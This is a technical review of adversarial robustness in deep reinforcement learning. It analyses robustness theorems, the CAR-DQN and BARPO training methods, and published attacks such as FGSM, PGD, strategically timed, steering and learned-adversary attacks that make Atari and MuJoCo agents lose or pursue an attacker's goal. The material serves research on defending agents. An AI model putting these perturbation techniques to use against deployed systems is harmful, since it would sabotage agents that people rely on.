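For a greedy policy, D is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is therefore either 0 or 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. But all values in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower a value by more than 200. The proof also omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. Restoring it makes the constant 20,000, which is still far above 200.

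The theorem thus guarantees no loss if no decision can change, but is uninformative if even one can. The limit on the loss is 19,802 whether 99.6 per cent of an agent's decisions are certified or none are. The limit can be informative for policies that assign probabilities to actions, but only when D is below about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify a training penalty on changes in the action.

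A more informative calculation follows from the definitions of V and Q. Suppose the adversary makes the agent take action a in state s just once and then leaves it alone. The expected loss is V(s) − Q(s,a), with both values calculated for the agent's own policy. Adding these losses along an attacked episode, with the usual discount, gives the total:

V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = E[ g₀ + γ g₁ + γ² g₂ + … ], where g_t = V(s_t) − Q(s_t,a_t)

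In the sum, each V(s_t) after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving the starting value minus the rewards the agent collects. In the three-state example, each wrong action reduces the value by 100 − 99 = 1 when the agent follows the best ordinary policy. An agent that takes a wrong action at every step therefore loses 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the whole value. The formula requires the true values and the attacked episode, so it is more useful for explaining a loss than for predicting one.

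### When the best ordinary policy is also robust

The adversary in the example could make any state look like any other, but an adversary that can change each pixel by at most one grey level has much less freedom. In 2024, Li and colleagues argued that the best action almost always stays the same under such an adversary, even though the network's choice may change.

The consistency assumption is that, in every state, all the observations the adversary may show have the same best action under Q\* as the true state. If this holds, an agent that follows Q\* takes the best action for the true state whatever the adversary shows it. It earns as much under attack as without one, and no policy can earn more. The best ordinary policy, which is deterministic, is therefore also an optimal robust policy, and robustness does not require a lower score.

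The follow-up paper by Li and colleagues in 2025 replaced the assumption with a restriction on the adversary. In their intrinsic state-adversarial decision process (ISA-MDP), the adversary may show only observations in B(s) that have the same best action as s. The same conclusion follows. How far it applies to real attacks depends on how often those attacks stay within this restriction.

Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. They prove that every exceptional state is within the budget ε of a state where either two actions tie for best or Q\* jumps and the best action changes. They estimate the total volume of exceptional states at about ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state.

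Actions a and b tie where Q\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,b). This is one equation, so the tied states usually form a surface. Suppose the state is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the best action is "left" in one half and "right" in the other. The ties form a line, and the states within ε of it form a strip of width 2ε. With ε at 0.01, the strip covers 2 per cent of the square. The ε² estimate, which assumes that ties occur only at isolated points, would give 0.01 per cent.

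The region can be far larger when the state has many dimensions. Suppose the best action depended on whether the average brightness of an Atari observation was above one half. If every input were random, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.0017, while a budget of 1/255 can shift it by 0.0039. An attacker could then move about 98 per cent of all possible pictures across the boundary. Nearly all of these pictures are noise that no game would produce, so the region's volume is a poor guide to how often exceptions occur in play.

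A skilled agent may spend most of its time in states where two actions have nearly equal values. To balance a pole, for example, it must push left when the pole leans one way and right when it leans the other. The better the agent balances, the closer the pole stays to the position where the best push changes direction.

With these near-ties, the best ordinary policy may no longer be exactly the best robust one, but it loses little as long as Q\* changes slowly. Suppose no allowed change of observation alters any Q\* value by more than c. An agent that follows Q\* but sees ŝ takes the best action for ŝ, which in the true state is worse than the best action by at most 2c. By the sum in the previous subsection, the total loss is then at most 2c/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ is 0.99 and c is 0.001.

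Where Q\* jumps, a wrong action can greatly reduce the return. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with an inaccurate position reading. If the error is larger than the distance to the wall, the car can get the same reading whether the road ahead is clear or blocked. The adversary has then hidden which is the case, and training cannot teach the agent to tell from that reading alone.

In images, this can happen when an important object is faint. If a pixel has a grey level of 100 without the object and 102 with it, an adversary with a budget of one level can show 101 in both cases. The adversary can hide the whole object this way only if every one of its pixels is within two levels of the background. The ball in Pong stands out far more than that, so the assumption is plausible there. It is less plausible for a camera in fog, or when the budget is large.

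Even an unaltered observation can lack relevant information. In Space Invaders, for example, the 2013 Atari agent could not see the blinking lasers. Li and colleagues' theory, however, assumes that an unaltered observation shows the full state.

The theory also treats every altered observation as another state with its own Q\* values. The game can't produce a Pong screen with scattered changes of one grey level, so that screen's Q\* values have no natural definition. A more direct test of whether a robust policy exists is to check whether two real states that need different actions can be made to look the same. If they can't, a policy could in principle recognise the true state behind every altered picture and play perfectly, though training might not find that policy. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training mainly to the way it averages errors.

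### Robustness and score in practice

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested whether training can achieve both goals. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents move the joints of simulated robots, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. They trained some agents normally and others against an approximation of each agent's strongest adversary, then tried six attacks on each agent, including two that use adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the most damaging one. BARPO is the researchers' own method.

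| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

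Training against the adversary made the agents much more robust but reduced their normal return by between 32 and 72 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that robustness and normal return need not conflict, because standard and adversarial training have the same best policy in an ISA-MDP. But policy-gradient training stops wherever small changes to the policy no longer help, which may be far from the best policy. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the training objective for fragile policies. This can leave a robust but poor policy surrounded by worse ones, so training cannot reach a better one by small steps. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at such a point.

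BARPO trains agents against a less damaging adversary, which looks for the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities rather than the one that most reduces its return. It combines this with some standard training. Without an attack, the resulting agents scored higher than standard ones on two tasks, and 4 and 7 per cent lower on the other two. Most of the score lost in adversarial training was therefore avoidable. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with PPO also suggest that robustness does not have to lower the return without an attack. On a simulated humanoid, their penalty on changes in the action raised that return from about 5,271 to as much as 6,624.

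Even so, the worst attack reduced the BARPO agents' normal return by 34 to 64 per cent. Better training might reduce this loss further, but some of it may be unavoidable. Actions in MuJoCo are continuous forces. If the best force varies smoothly with a joint's angle, slightly different angles have slightly different best forces, so the exact consistency condition fails almost everywhere.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, January 2026) proposes adjusting the adversary's strength to the agent's situation. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open ground, where nearby positions lead to similar results, an attacker can remove almost all the information from the observation and the agent can still recover. If the attacker does this on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, even with unlimited training.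 An adversary of constant strength is therefore likely to be too weak in the open or too strong on the bridge.

An attack is "reward-preserving" at level α if a policy adapted to it can still obtain the worst-case value plus at least a fraction α of the difference between that value and the normal value. If an action is normally worth 10 and is worth 2 under the worst attack, a reward-preserving attack with α at 0.6 must leave it worth at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8. The observations allowed in an ISA-MDP meet this condition even with α at 1, because an agent that follows Q\* loses no value.

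However, the condition concerns a policy adapted to the attack, and the agent under attack may not have one. In the three-state example, the adversary showed state 2 in place of state 1, and state 1 in place of the others. A policy adapted to this attack would move on seeing state 2, stay on seeing state 1, and earn the full 100. The attack therefore preserves all the reward in Schott and colleagues' sense, even though the best ordinary policy earns nothing under it.

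The experiments used the HalfCheetah task and started from an agent trained with soft actor-critic, which learns both Q-values and a policy. Another network estimated how much return the agent would still get at each attack strength, and the program used these estimates to set the strength at every step. Agents trained against an attack of constant strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained at random strengths coped with a wider range, but the agent trained with α at 0.6 got higher returns than those agents, both with and without an attack. These results come from one task and three training runs per setting.

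None of these MuJoCo results transfers directly to deep Q-networks. The explanation based on poor stopping points applies to training that adjusts a policy to increase its return, whereas a deep Q-network is trained to reduce its Bellman error. An attack that slightly changes a joint reading can shift the robot's force a little at every step, but a deep Q-network's action either stays the same or switches completely. The robots' observations are also much smaller than screen images, with 17 numbers for Walker2d and 111 for Ant, and an altered reading usually describes another position the robot could be in. A Pong screen altered by one grey level still shows where the ball is, so there is less reason to expect an unavoidable loss of score.

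## Average error, worst-case error and fragile value functions

If the best ordinary policy for Pong also withstands small changes to the screen, the policy that ordinary Q-learning is designed to find is already robust. Yet the agents it produces lose every point under attack. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed that this happens because training makes the network's error small on average, which does not rule out rare errors very close to every situation the agent meets.

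### A value function with fifty spikes

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent can go left or right. Going right is worth 10 in every state and going left is worth 9, so the action gap is always 1. A network has learned these values exactly, except at 50 spikes centred on 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. Each spike is one millionth wide, and inside it the network's estimate for going left is 11.

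The network's average error for going left is 50 × 0.000001 × 2 = 0.0001. The agent goes the wrong way in 0.005 per cent of states, or about one decision in 20,000 if it visits all states equally often. But every state lies within 0.01 of a spike, so an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.01 can move it onto a spike at every step and make the agent always go left.

The average is one of a family of measures called p-norms. If e(s) is the error in state s, then

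‖e‖_p = ( ∫ |e(s)|^p ds )^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the average absolute error, and when p is 2, it is the root mean square error. As p grows, large errors count for more, and the infinity norm is the largest error.

| Measure | Spikes 10⁻⁶ wide | Spikes 10⁻¹² wide |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000000001 |
| p = 2 | 0.014 | 0.000014 |
| p = 10 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| p = ∞ | 2 | 2 |

For any Lp norm with finite p, narrowing the spikes can make the measured error arbitrarily small, but the attacker still succeeds completely. Only the infinity norm is unaffected by the spikes' width.

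### A small error everywhere

A limit on the largest error does protect the agent. Suppose every Q-value is within δ of its correct value, and a is the best action in a state where the true action gap exceeds 2δ. For any other action b,

Q(s,a) ≥ Q\*(s,a) − δ > Q\*(s,b) + δ ≥ Q(s,b)

so the network ranks a first. The same holds for an altered observation: if its best action is the same as the true state's, and its gap exceeds 2δ, the attack fails.

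This requires high accuracy. In cell A of the corridor, with gamma at 0.99, δ must be below 0.0495, half the gap. If the true gaps on Seaquest resemble the average of 0.04 that Wang and colleagues measured, δ would have to be below 0.02, which is about 0.13 per cent of the average state value. It would have to be lower still in states with narrower gaps.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since adding 50 to every correct Q-value changes no decision.

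### Theorem 5.1

Li and colleagues make this contrast precise for one decision process constructed for the purpose. The state s lies between −1 and 1, and the two actions move it a small step left or right. The reward is ks for moving right and −ks for moving left, where k is a positive constant. The best policy moves away from zero, and the action gap is more than 2k|s|, so it can be very narrow near zero.

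Their Theorem 5.1 says that a decision process exists for which both of these statements hold, with ε as the attacker's budget:

- For every finite p of at least 1 and every δ above 0, there is a function Q with ‖Q − Q\*‖_p ≤ δ whose greedy policy is wrong only on a set of states of size O(δ), although an attacker can cause a wrong action in a set as large as the whole state space.
- For every sufficiently small δ, every function Q with ‖Q − Q\*‖_∞ ≤ δ has a greedy policy that is wrong only on a set of size O(δ), and an attacker can cause a wrong action only on a set of size 2ε + O(δ).

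O(δ) means at most some constant times δ, and in the proof the constant is 2/k. If k is 1, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.05, the vulnerable states have a total length of at most 0.12 out of 2, or 6 per cent. Most of that length is the strip within ε of zero, where an attacker can show the agent a state from the other side of zero. Even exact Q\* values don't protect the agent there, because these states violate the consistency assumption of the previous section.

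The proof of the first statement lowers the best action's value in many narrow dips instead of raising the worse action's value in spikes. The dips become deeper and narrower as their number grows. When gamma is 0.99, each dip is more than 100 deep, which exceeds the whole range of possible values, though the example above shows that much smaller errors would be enough.

The theorem shows that a small average error does not guarantee robustness, because some functions with a small average error are fragile. This is weaker than showing the "necessity" of the infinity norm, as Li and colleagues describe it. Other functions with a small average error are robust, and a function can be robust even with a large error everywhere, as the example of adding 50 shows. The theorem also does not establish which functions a neural network will learn.

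### From Bellman error to value error

Because Q\* is unknown, training reduces the Bellman error instead of the distance to Q\*. The Bellman error is TQ − Q, where TQ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from the current values. Li and colleagues ask when a small Bellman error guarantees values close to Q\*.

They call the Bellman equation stable from the q-norm to the p-norm if there are positive constants δ and C such that every Q with ‖TQ − Q‖_q < δ satisfies

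‖Q − Q\*‖_p < C ‖TQ − Q‖_q

For the infinity norm on both sides, the guarantee follows from the fact that T shrinks differences by a factor of gamma. The distance from Q to Q\* is at most the distance from Q to TQ plus the distance from TQ to Q\*, and the second of these is at most γ times the distance from Q to Q\*. Therefore

‖Q − Q\*‖_∞ ≤ ‖TQ − Q‖_∞ / (1 − γ)

With gamma at 0.99, the largest value error can be 100 times the largest Bellman error, so guaranteeing the right choice in cell A of the corridor would require a Bellman error below 0.0005 in every state. No smaller factor works in general, because adding a constant c to every correct value produces a Bellman error of only 0.01c. That particular error is harmless because it doesn't change which action has the highest value.

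For other norms, Li and colleagues prove two results:

- There is a decision process for which the equation is not stable from the q-norm to the p-norm whenever 1 ≤ q < p ≤ ∞.
- For any decision process, it is stable from the q-norm to the p-norm if p ≤ q ≤ ∞, C_p < 1/γ, and p is at least 1 and at least log(|A| μ(S)) / log(1/(γC_p)).

Here |A| is the number of actions, μ(S) is the volume of the state space, and C_p measures how concentrated the next-state probabilities can be. C_p approaches 1 as p grows. For 18 actions, a state space of volume 1 and a gamma of 0.99, the last condition requires p to be at least 288 even if C_p is 1. The result therefore provides little assurance for networks trained to minimize an ordinary average error.

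The proof of instability again adds a spike, of height h and width w, to the better action's value at one place. This creates a Bellman error in only three narrow strips, one at the spike itself and one a step to either side, at the states from which the agent can reach it. If h is 1 and w is one millionth, the Bellman error adds up to at most three millionths over the whole state space, while the largest value error is 1.

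An agent visits some states more often than others, so Li and colleagues multiply each error by d(s,a), the agent's visitation density for that state and action, before taking the norm. They conclude that, with this weighting, a small infinity norm of the Bellman error still guarantees a small value error in every p-norm, but a small q-norm of the Bellman error does not guarantee a small p-norm of the value error when q is less than p.

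The positive half of that result requires d to stay above some positive number everywhere. Atari games never draw the altered screens, so random exploration cannot ensure this there, although Li and colleagues argue that it does. In their appendix, they prove that stability can fail for every choice of p and q, including infinity, when the visited states are a discrete set, which describes a games console more literally. Their counterexample has a weighted Bellman error of exactly zero. Its values are perfect on all the visited states and their neighbours one step away, but wrong by any chosen amount everywhere else.

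Even an agent's worst error over all the frames it has seen does not limit its errors on altered frames. A loss can limit those errors only if it is computed on altered frames.

### How the CAR-DQN loss looks at altered frames

CAR-DQN, short for Consistent Adversarial Robust Deep Q-Network, is the training method that Li and colleagues derive from this theory. They start from the weighted infinity norm:

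sup_{s,a} d(s,a) |TQ(s,a) − Q(s,a)|

where "sup" is the largest value over all states and actions. They then rewrite it with a search over the observations ŝ that the attacker may show in state s:

sup_{s,a} d(s,a) max_ŝ |TQ(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a)|

The paper treats the two expressions as equal. They are equal without the weights, because a search over every state already includes every neighbour, but they can differ with the weights. Suppose a real frame has weight 1 and no error, and an altered version of it has weight 0 and an error of 10. The first expression leaves out the altered frame, while the second gives 10. The search over neighbours is therefore an additional requirement, and it fixes the problem shown by the discrete case.

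A further change is needed because the game never responds to an altered frame, so the program cannot sample TQ(ŝ,a). CAR-DQN uses TQ(s,a), the target from the true state:

sup_{s,a} d(s,a) max_ŝ |TQ(s,a) − Q(ŝ,a)|

Li and colleagues prove that this substitution changes the loss by at most the largest weighted difference between TQ(ŝ,a) and TQ(s,a). If rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state, that difference is at most a constant times the budget. The substitution arguably suits the problem better than the original expression, because the agent should value an altered screen as it would the unaltered one.

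Finally, using only the worst experience in a batch would waste the others. CAR-DQN therefore computes the largest error fᵢ within the budget around each sampled observation and minimises a weighted sum:

Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ, where αᵢ = e^(fᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ/λ)

A small λ (lambda) puts nearly all the weight on the experience with the largest error, and an infinite λ gives the ordinary average. For errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 with λ at 1, the weights are 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73, and the loss is 1.55 instead of the average of 0.87. But if all the errors in a batch are below 0.1 at the same λ, the weights differ by at most 11 per cent, and the loss is close to the average.

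The program finds each fᵢ either with PGD, which may miss the worst altered input, or with interval bounds. The interval method carries the possible range of every pixel through the network layer by layer. The resulting range is guaranteed to contain the output but may be too wide. Training starts from an ordinary agent, raises the budget from 0 to 1/255 over four million steps, and then continues at the full budget for another half a million steps.

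CAR-DQN's inner search closely resembles adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes Behzadan and Munir's 2017 method, which periodically adds altered observations to a DQN's replay buffer. The alterations maximise the temporal-difference error, the Bellman error for a single experience. CAR-DQN searches for much the same alterations, so its success could come more from training on altered frames than from using a different norm.

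### The experiment on four games

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained agents with losses based on the 1-norm, the 2-norm and their approximation to the infinity norm. They varied λ in a separate experiment. The table gives average scores without an attack and then under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Loss | Searches altered frames | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
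|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | No | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 43,795 / 0 |
| 2-norm | No | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 30,620 / 0 |
| Infinity norm, λ = 1 | Yes | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| Average over the batch, λ = ∞ | Yes | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326.0 / 1,316.0 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| Worst in the batch, λ = 0 | Yes | 21.0 / 21.0 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,307.5 / 1,288.5 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

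The first three rows appear to strongly support the theory. The attack reduced the score almost to the minimum in seven of eight cases with the 1-norm and 2-norm losses, but it barely reduced the scores of the infinity-norm agents.

The exception is the 2-norm agent on Freeway, which scored 21.8 without an attack and 21.7 with one, but Li and colleagues still describe the scores of the 1-norm and 2-norm agents under attack as close to the lowest in each game. The result is consistent with Theorem 5.1, which shows only that fragile functions exist, but it contradicts any claim that a 2-norm loss always produces one. Without an attack, the agent also scored about a third lower than the 1-norm agent. It may have learned to press "up" almost regardless of the traffic, in which case changing its input would have little effect. Recordings of its actions would show whether it did.

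A larger problem is that the first three rows change two things at once. The infinity-norm agents learn from a loss that emphasises the worst experiences, and they also search altered frames, which ordinary training doesn't do. The fourth row tests the search without that emphasis, using agents that averaged the loss over the batch as in ordinary training. They stayed robust on three games, but on Road Runner they lost 10 per cent of their score under attack, compared with 3 per cent for agents with λ at 1. Taking only the worst experience worked badly on Road Runner even without an attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to wasted samples.

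Most of the robustness therefore comes from the search around each frame, with some further benefit from weighting the worse experiences. The spike example shows why averaging across frames can be enough. The average error there is 0.0001, but every state has a spike within 0.01, so the largest error within that distance of each state, averaged over all states, is 2. A loss computed this way would detect the spikes. There is still no comparison with an agent trained on the worst ordinary Bellman error in each batch, without any search. The result for discrete states gives no reason to expect such an agent to be robust.

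The label "1-norm" is also imprecise for ordinary training. Li and colleagues write the DQN loss as an average absolute error, but the original program used a clipped squared error, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear for larger ones. CAR-DQN uses this function, known as the Huber loss, in place of the absolute value. The difference from the original loss does not affect the theoretical argument, because Theorem 5.1 covers every finite p, but neither of the first two rows reproduces that loss exactly.

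### Spikes or slopes?

Trained networks probably do not contain spikes like those in the example. To reverse the order of the two actions and restore it within one millionth of a unit of input, the difference between their Q-values would have to change at a rate of at least four million per unit. With a single input, a function that changed much more slowly could not be badly wrong near every state without also having a noticeable average error.

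Because pictures have so many inputs, a function of them can have a largest error far above its average error without having any spikes. The linear function in the earlier calculation has none, yet under changes of one grey level its largest error is about 200 times its average. An average error, even one that included randomly altered frames, would therefore barely reflect the effect of the changes an attacker uses.

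The averaging argument and the linear one are therefore compatible. The linear argument explains how a harmful picture can lie so close to a harmless one, since gradients add up over thousands of inputs. The averaging argument explains why training does nothing to correct the network's error on the harmful picture. Neither argument depends on the Bellman equation. Image classifiers also learn by minimising an average loss, and a 2025 follow-up paper by Li and colleagues extends the averaging argument to networks that output action probabilities. It measures the distance between two policies in each state and contrasts the average over states with the maximum. The averaging argument thus fits the finding that policy networks also fail when somewhat larger input changes are allowed, which narrow gaps between Q-values do not explain. But it does not explain why deep Q-networks fail under smaller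 changes than policy networks do.

### Can the error be small everywhere?

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, doubt that training can make an agent respond consistently to all similar observations, because there are too many of them. They argue that agents trained for consistency are harder to fool, but that a successful attack hurts them just as much. They propose treating an observation as evidence about the true state, which may be any state close enough for the attacker to have disguised. The agent forms a belief by assigning a probability to each possible true state, and training reduces the expected loss of return under attack while raising the ordinary return.

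In the spike example, an agent of this kind could still choose the right action despite the flawed values. Suppose it sees 0.51, the centre of a spike, and knows that the attacker can shift the input by at most 0.01. The true state could then be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.52. If the agent treats all of these states as equally likely and averages its Q-values over them, it gets 9.0001 for going left and 10 for going right, so it goes right. The largest error is still 2, but the decision no longer depends on the value at a single point. With 28,224 inputs, the average is much harder to compute. An attacker can also make some true states more likely than others, so the agent needs a realistic belief about how the attacker behaves.

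## Attack experiments with full access to the network

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the trained network and can compute how each output changes with each pixel. The agent plays complete games with its weights fixed, while the attacker's program alters the images before they reach the network. The drop in score measures the damage, which the theory alone cannot predict.

### Altering every frame

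In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four Atari games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five networks from different random starting weights with each of three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. From each set of five, they kept up to three networks that reached at least 80 per cent of the best score late in training. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, they kept only one. Every reported score is an average over ten games.

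The researchers used FGSM, recomputing the attack for each frame, with separate versions for the infinity norm, the 2-norm and the 1-norm. They chose it because it was fast, accepting that slower methods might succeed more often. The attack lowered scores substantially in all four games and for all three algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more.

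A change this small is lost when the input is stored in 8-bit format, so only an attacker with access to the numbers that enter the network can use it. The result is better evidence of how sensitive the network is than of what someone could do to a screen or a camera.

Later studies usually allow changes of up to one full grey level, or 1/255. Li and colleagues tested an undefended DQN with this limit over 50 games per setting. They used ten-step PGD and an attack that, like the 2017 attack, lowers the softmax probability of the agent's preferred action.

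| Game | No attack | PGD | Attack on the preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,317.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues had reported similar results in 2020. Under PGD, their DQN's score fell from 34.0 to 0.0 on Freeway and from 1,308.4 to 56.4 on Bank Heist. Li and colleagues built their agents on networks that Zhang and colleagues had released, so both groups may have attacked the same networks. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than two independent results would be. The released networks had trained for 6 million steps, about an eighth as many as the DQN of 2015.

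Random play scores −20.7 on Pong, 0 on Freeway and 11.5 on Road Runner, so the attacks made strong agents play as badly as random players or slightly worse. The scores can't fall much further in these games. They therefore aren't enough to tell whether the attacker has only confused the agent or can control what it does.

### Choosing when to attack

An attacker does not need to alter every frame, because only some wrong actions are costly.

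*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared four schedules for an FGSM attack on an A3C agent playing Pong. The agent took a single image of 42 by 42 pixels as input, and its critic estimated the value of each state. All four schedules used a budget of 0.001.

| Schedule | Altered frames per game | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbation for every frame | All | Agent fails |
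| Every tenth frame, the rest untouched | About 125 | Weak |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, reused in between | All | As strong as a new one each time |
| Only when the critic's value exceeds 1.4 | About 120 | Much stronger than every tenth frame |

Reused perturbations can keep working while the ball and paddles move, so the attacker needs only a tenth of the gradient computations. The last schedule alters about as many frames as the second but does far more damage, because it alters them when the agent is close to scoring.

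A high value is only a rough sign that the next action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent, for example, the value is high but no action can change the result. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead measured how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. For a DQN, they applied a softmax to the Q-values and subtracted the lowest probability from the highest. The difference is 0 if three actions are all worth 0.7, but about 0.57 if one is worth 0.7 and the other two −0.9. The program attacked only when the difference exceeded a threshold, by searching for a change that would make the network choose its least preferred action. The search aimed for a change below 0.007 per pixel, or about 1.8 grey levels.

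"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tests a strategically timed attack, which alters the input only at selected steps, on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

Narrow gaps between Q-values can't fully explain this result, because the attack picks moments when the network has a strong preference. In the Pong example from the *Nature* paper, the values of "up" and "down" differed by about 1.6 when the ball was near the paddle. If the network were linear, reversing that difference with a budget of 0.007 would require absolute gradients that add up to at least 229, or about 0.008 per input. So if the agents that Lin and colleagues attacked had similar Q-values, those values must have changed steeply with the picture at the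 moments the attack picked. This fits what Wang and colleagues saw in Enduro.

### Steering the agent

Lin and colleagues also tried to bring the agent to a particular state, which they call an enchanting attack. It needs a second network, trained on recordings of the game, that predicts future frames from a sequence of actions. At each step, the attack works as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 possible sequences of actions and predict where each would lead.
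2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target picture, and sample new sequences that resemble them. Repeat this a few times and take the best sequence.
3. Alter the current observation so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence.
4. Observe the real result and plan again from there.

The attack alters every observation until the step at which the agent should reach the target. To make sure each target was reachable, the researchers took random actions from the same starting point and used the resulting state as the target. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the attacker's model of the game made less accurate predictions. Those failures came from the model, so they aren't evidence that the agents were harder to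 mislead. The success rates would be more informative if compared with how often an unattacked agent ends up near the target by chance, especially for targets only a few steps away.

An attacker who can practise on the game does not need to predict frames. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) placed a second network in front of a trained Pong DQN. This second network takes in the observation x and outputs a perturbation g(x), and the DQN computes its Q-values from x + g(x). The researchers trained the two networks as a single DQN, using ordinary Q-learning with a new reward, but updated only the perturbation network's weights. The new reward was 1 whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, and winning the point no longer counted.

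The researchers attacked eight agents, three released by OpenAI and five of their own. During 40,000 frames of normal play, these agents hit the middle about 100 times without aiming for it. Under the attack, they hit it about as often as DQNs trained from the start to do so. The attacked agents' weights had not changed, so altered pictures alone were enough to make them pursue a different goal competently.

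The attack altered every observation under a loose limit. The 2-norm of the perturbation could reach about 2.8, or roughly four grey levels per input if spread evenly over all 28,224. Tretschk and colleagues describe the changes as visible but too slight to interfere with a human player. They also tried a simpler attack, in which a DQN trained for the new goal picked an action at each step and FGSM was used to try to make the victim take it. This worked on 86 to 95 per cent of attempts against their own agents, but on only 49 to 61 per cent against OpenAI's. The perturbation network succeeded against both sets of agents.

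### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

The perturbation network was trained toward its own goal, and an adversary can be trained the same way to minimize the agent's score. Unlike FGSM and PGD, this adversary can plan ahead, causing the agent to make a harmless mistake now that leads to a damaging one later.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the theory of the SA-MDP to build such an adversary. It is a network that outputs a change to the observation, which the program then trims to the allowed size. Training the adversary requires observing the agent's play, but not access to the agent's weights or gradients.

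The learned adversary was tested on simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. Under one of the strongest earlier attacks, two of these robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, had barely moved and had earned less than a tenth of their normal return. The learned adversary, which altered every observation, made them run backwards and collect large negative returns.

The same paper has an example without a neural network. An agent crosses a grid containing traps, using a table of exactly correct values. The adversary can make the agent walk into a trap again and again by giving it a neighbouring cell as its position. Neighbouring cells often need different actions, so even perfect values give no protection. For Atari agents, however, Zhang and colleagues think the weakness comes mainly from the network.

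This method is hard to apply to screen images because the adversary has to learn a good value for each of 28,224 inputs. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) splits the task in two. A "director" uses reinforcement learning to learn which action to make the agent take in each state, and an "actor" uses the agent's gradients to find a change within the budget that produces that action. The director only has to choose among at most 18 actions. The researchers proved that, if both parts work perfectly, the result is the strongest possible adversary.

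The table shows their results for undefended DQN agents, averaged over 1,000 games. The attacks altered every observation and had the same budget within each row. The pixel-level adversary comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Gradient attack on the preferred action | Pixel-level adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
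| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 202 | 0 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

On Pong, the director and actor made the agent lose every point with changes of a twentieth of a grey level. The pixel-level adversary's method is also optimal in theory, and it had the same number of training steps, but it did little or no better than random noise because it had too much to learn.

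These DQNs would have seemed robust if tested only with the pixel-level adversary. A weak attack also gave a misleading result on the simulated robots. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, a walking robot trained with PPO normally earned a reward of about 4,620. An attack guided by the critic from the robot's own training reduced this to 4,589, while another attack, which first learned its own, smoother estimate of the Q-values, reduced it to 914.

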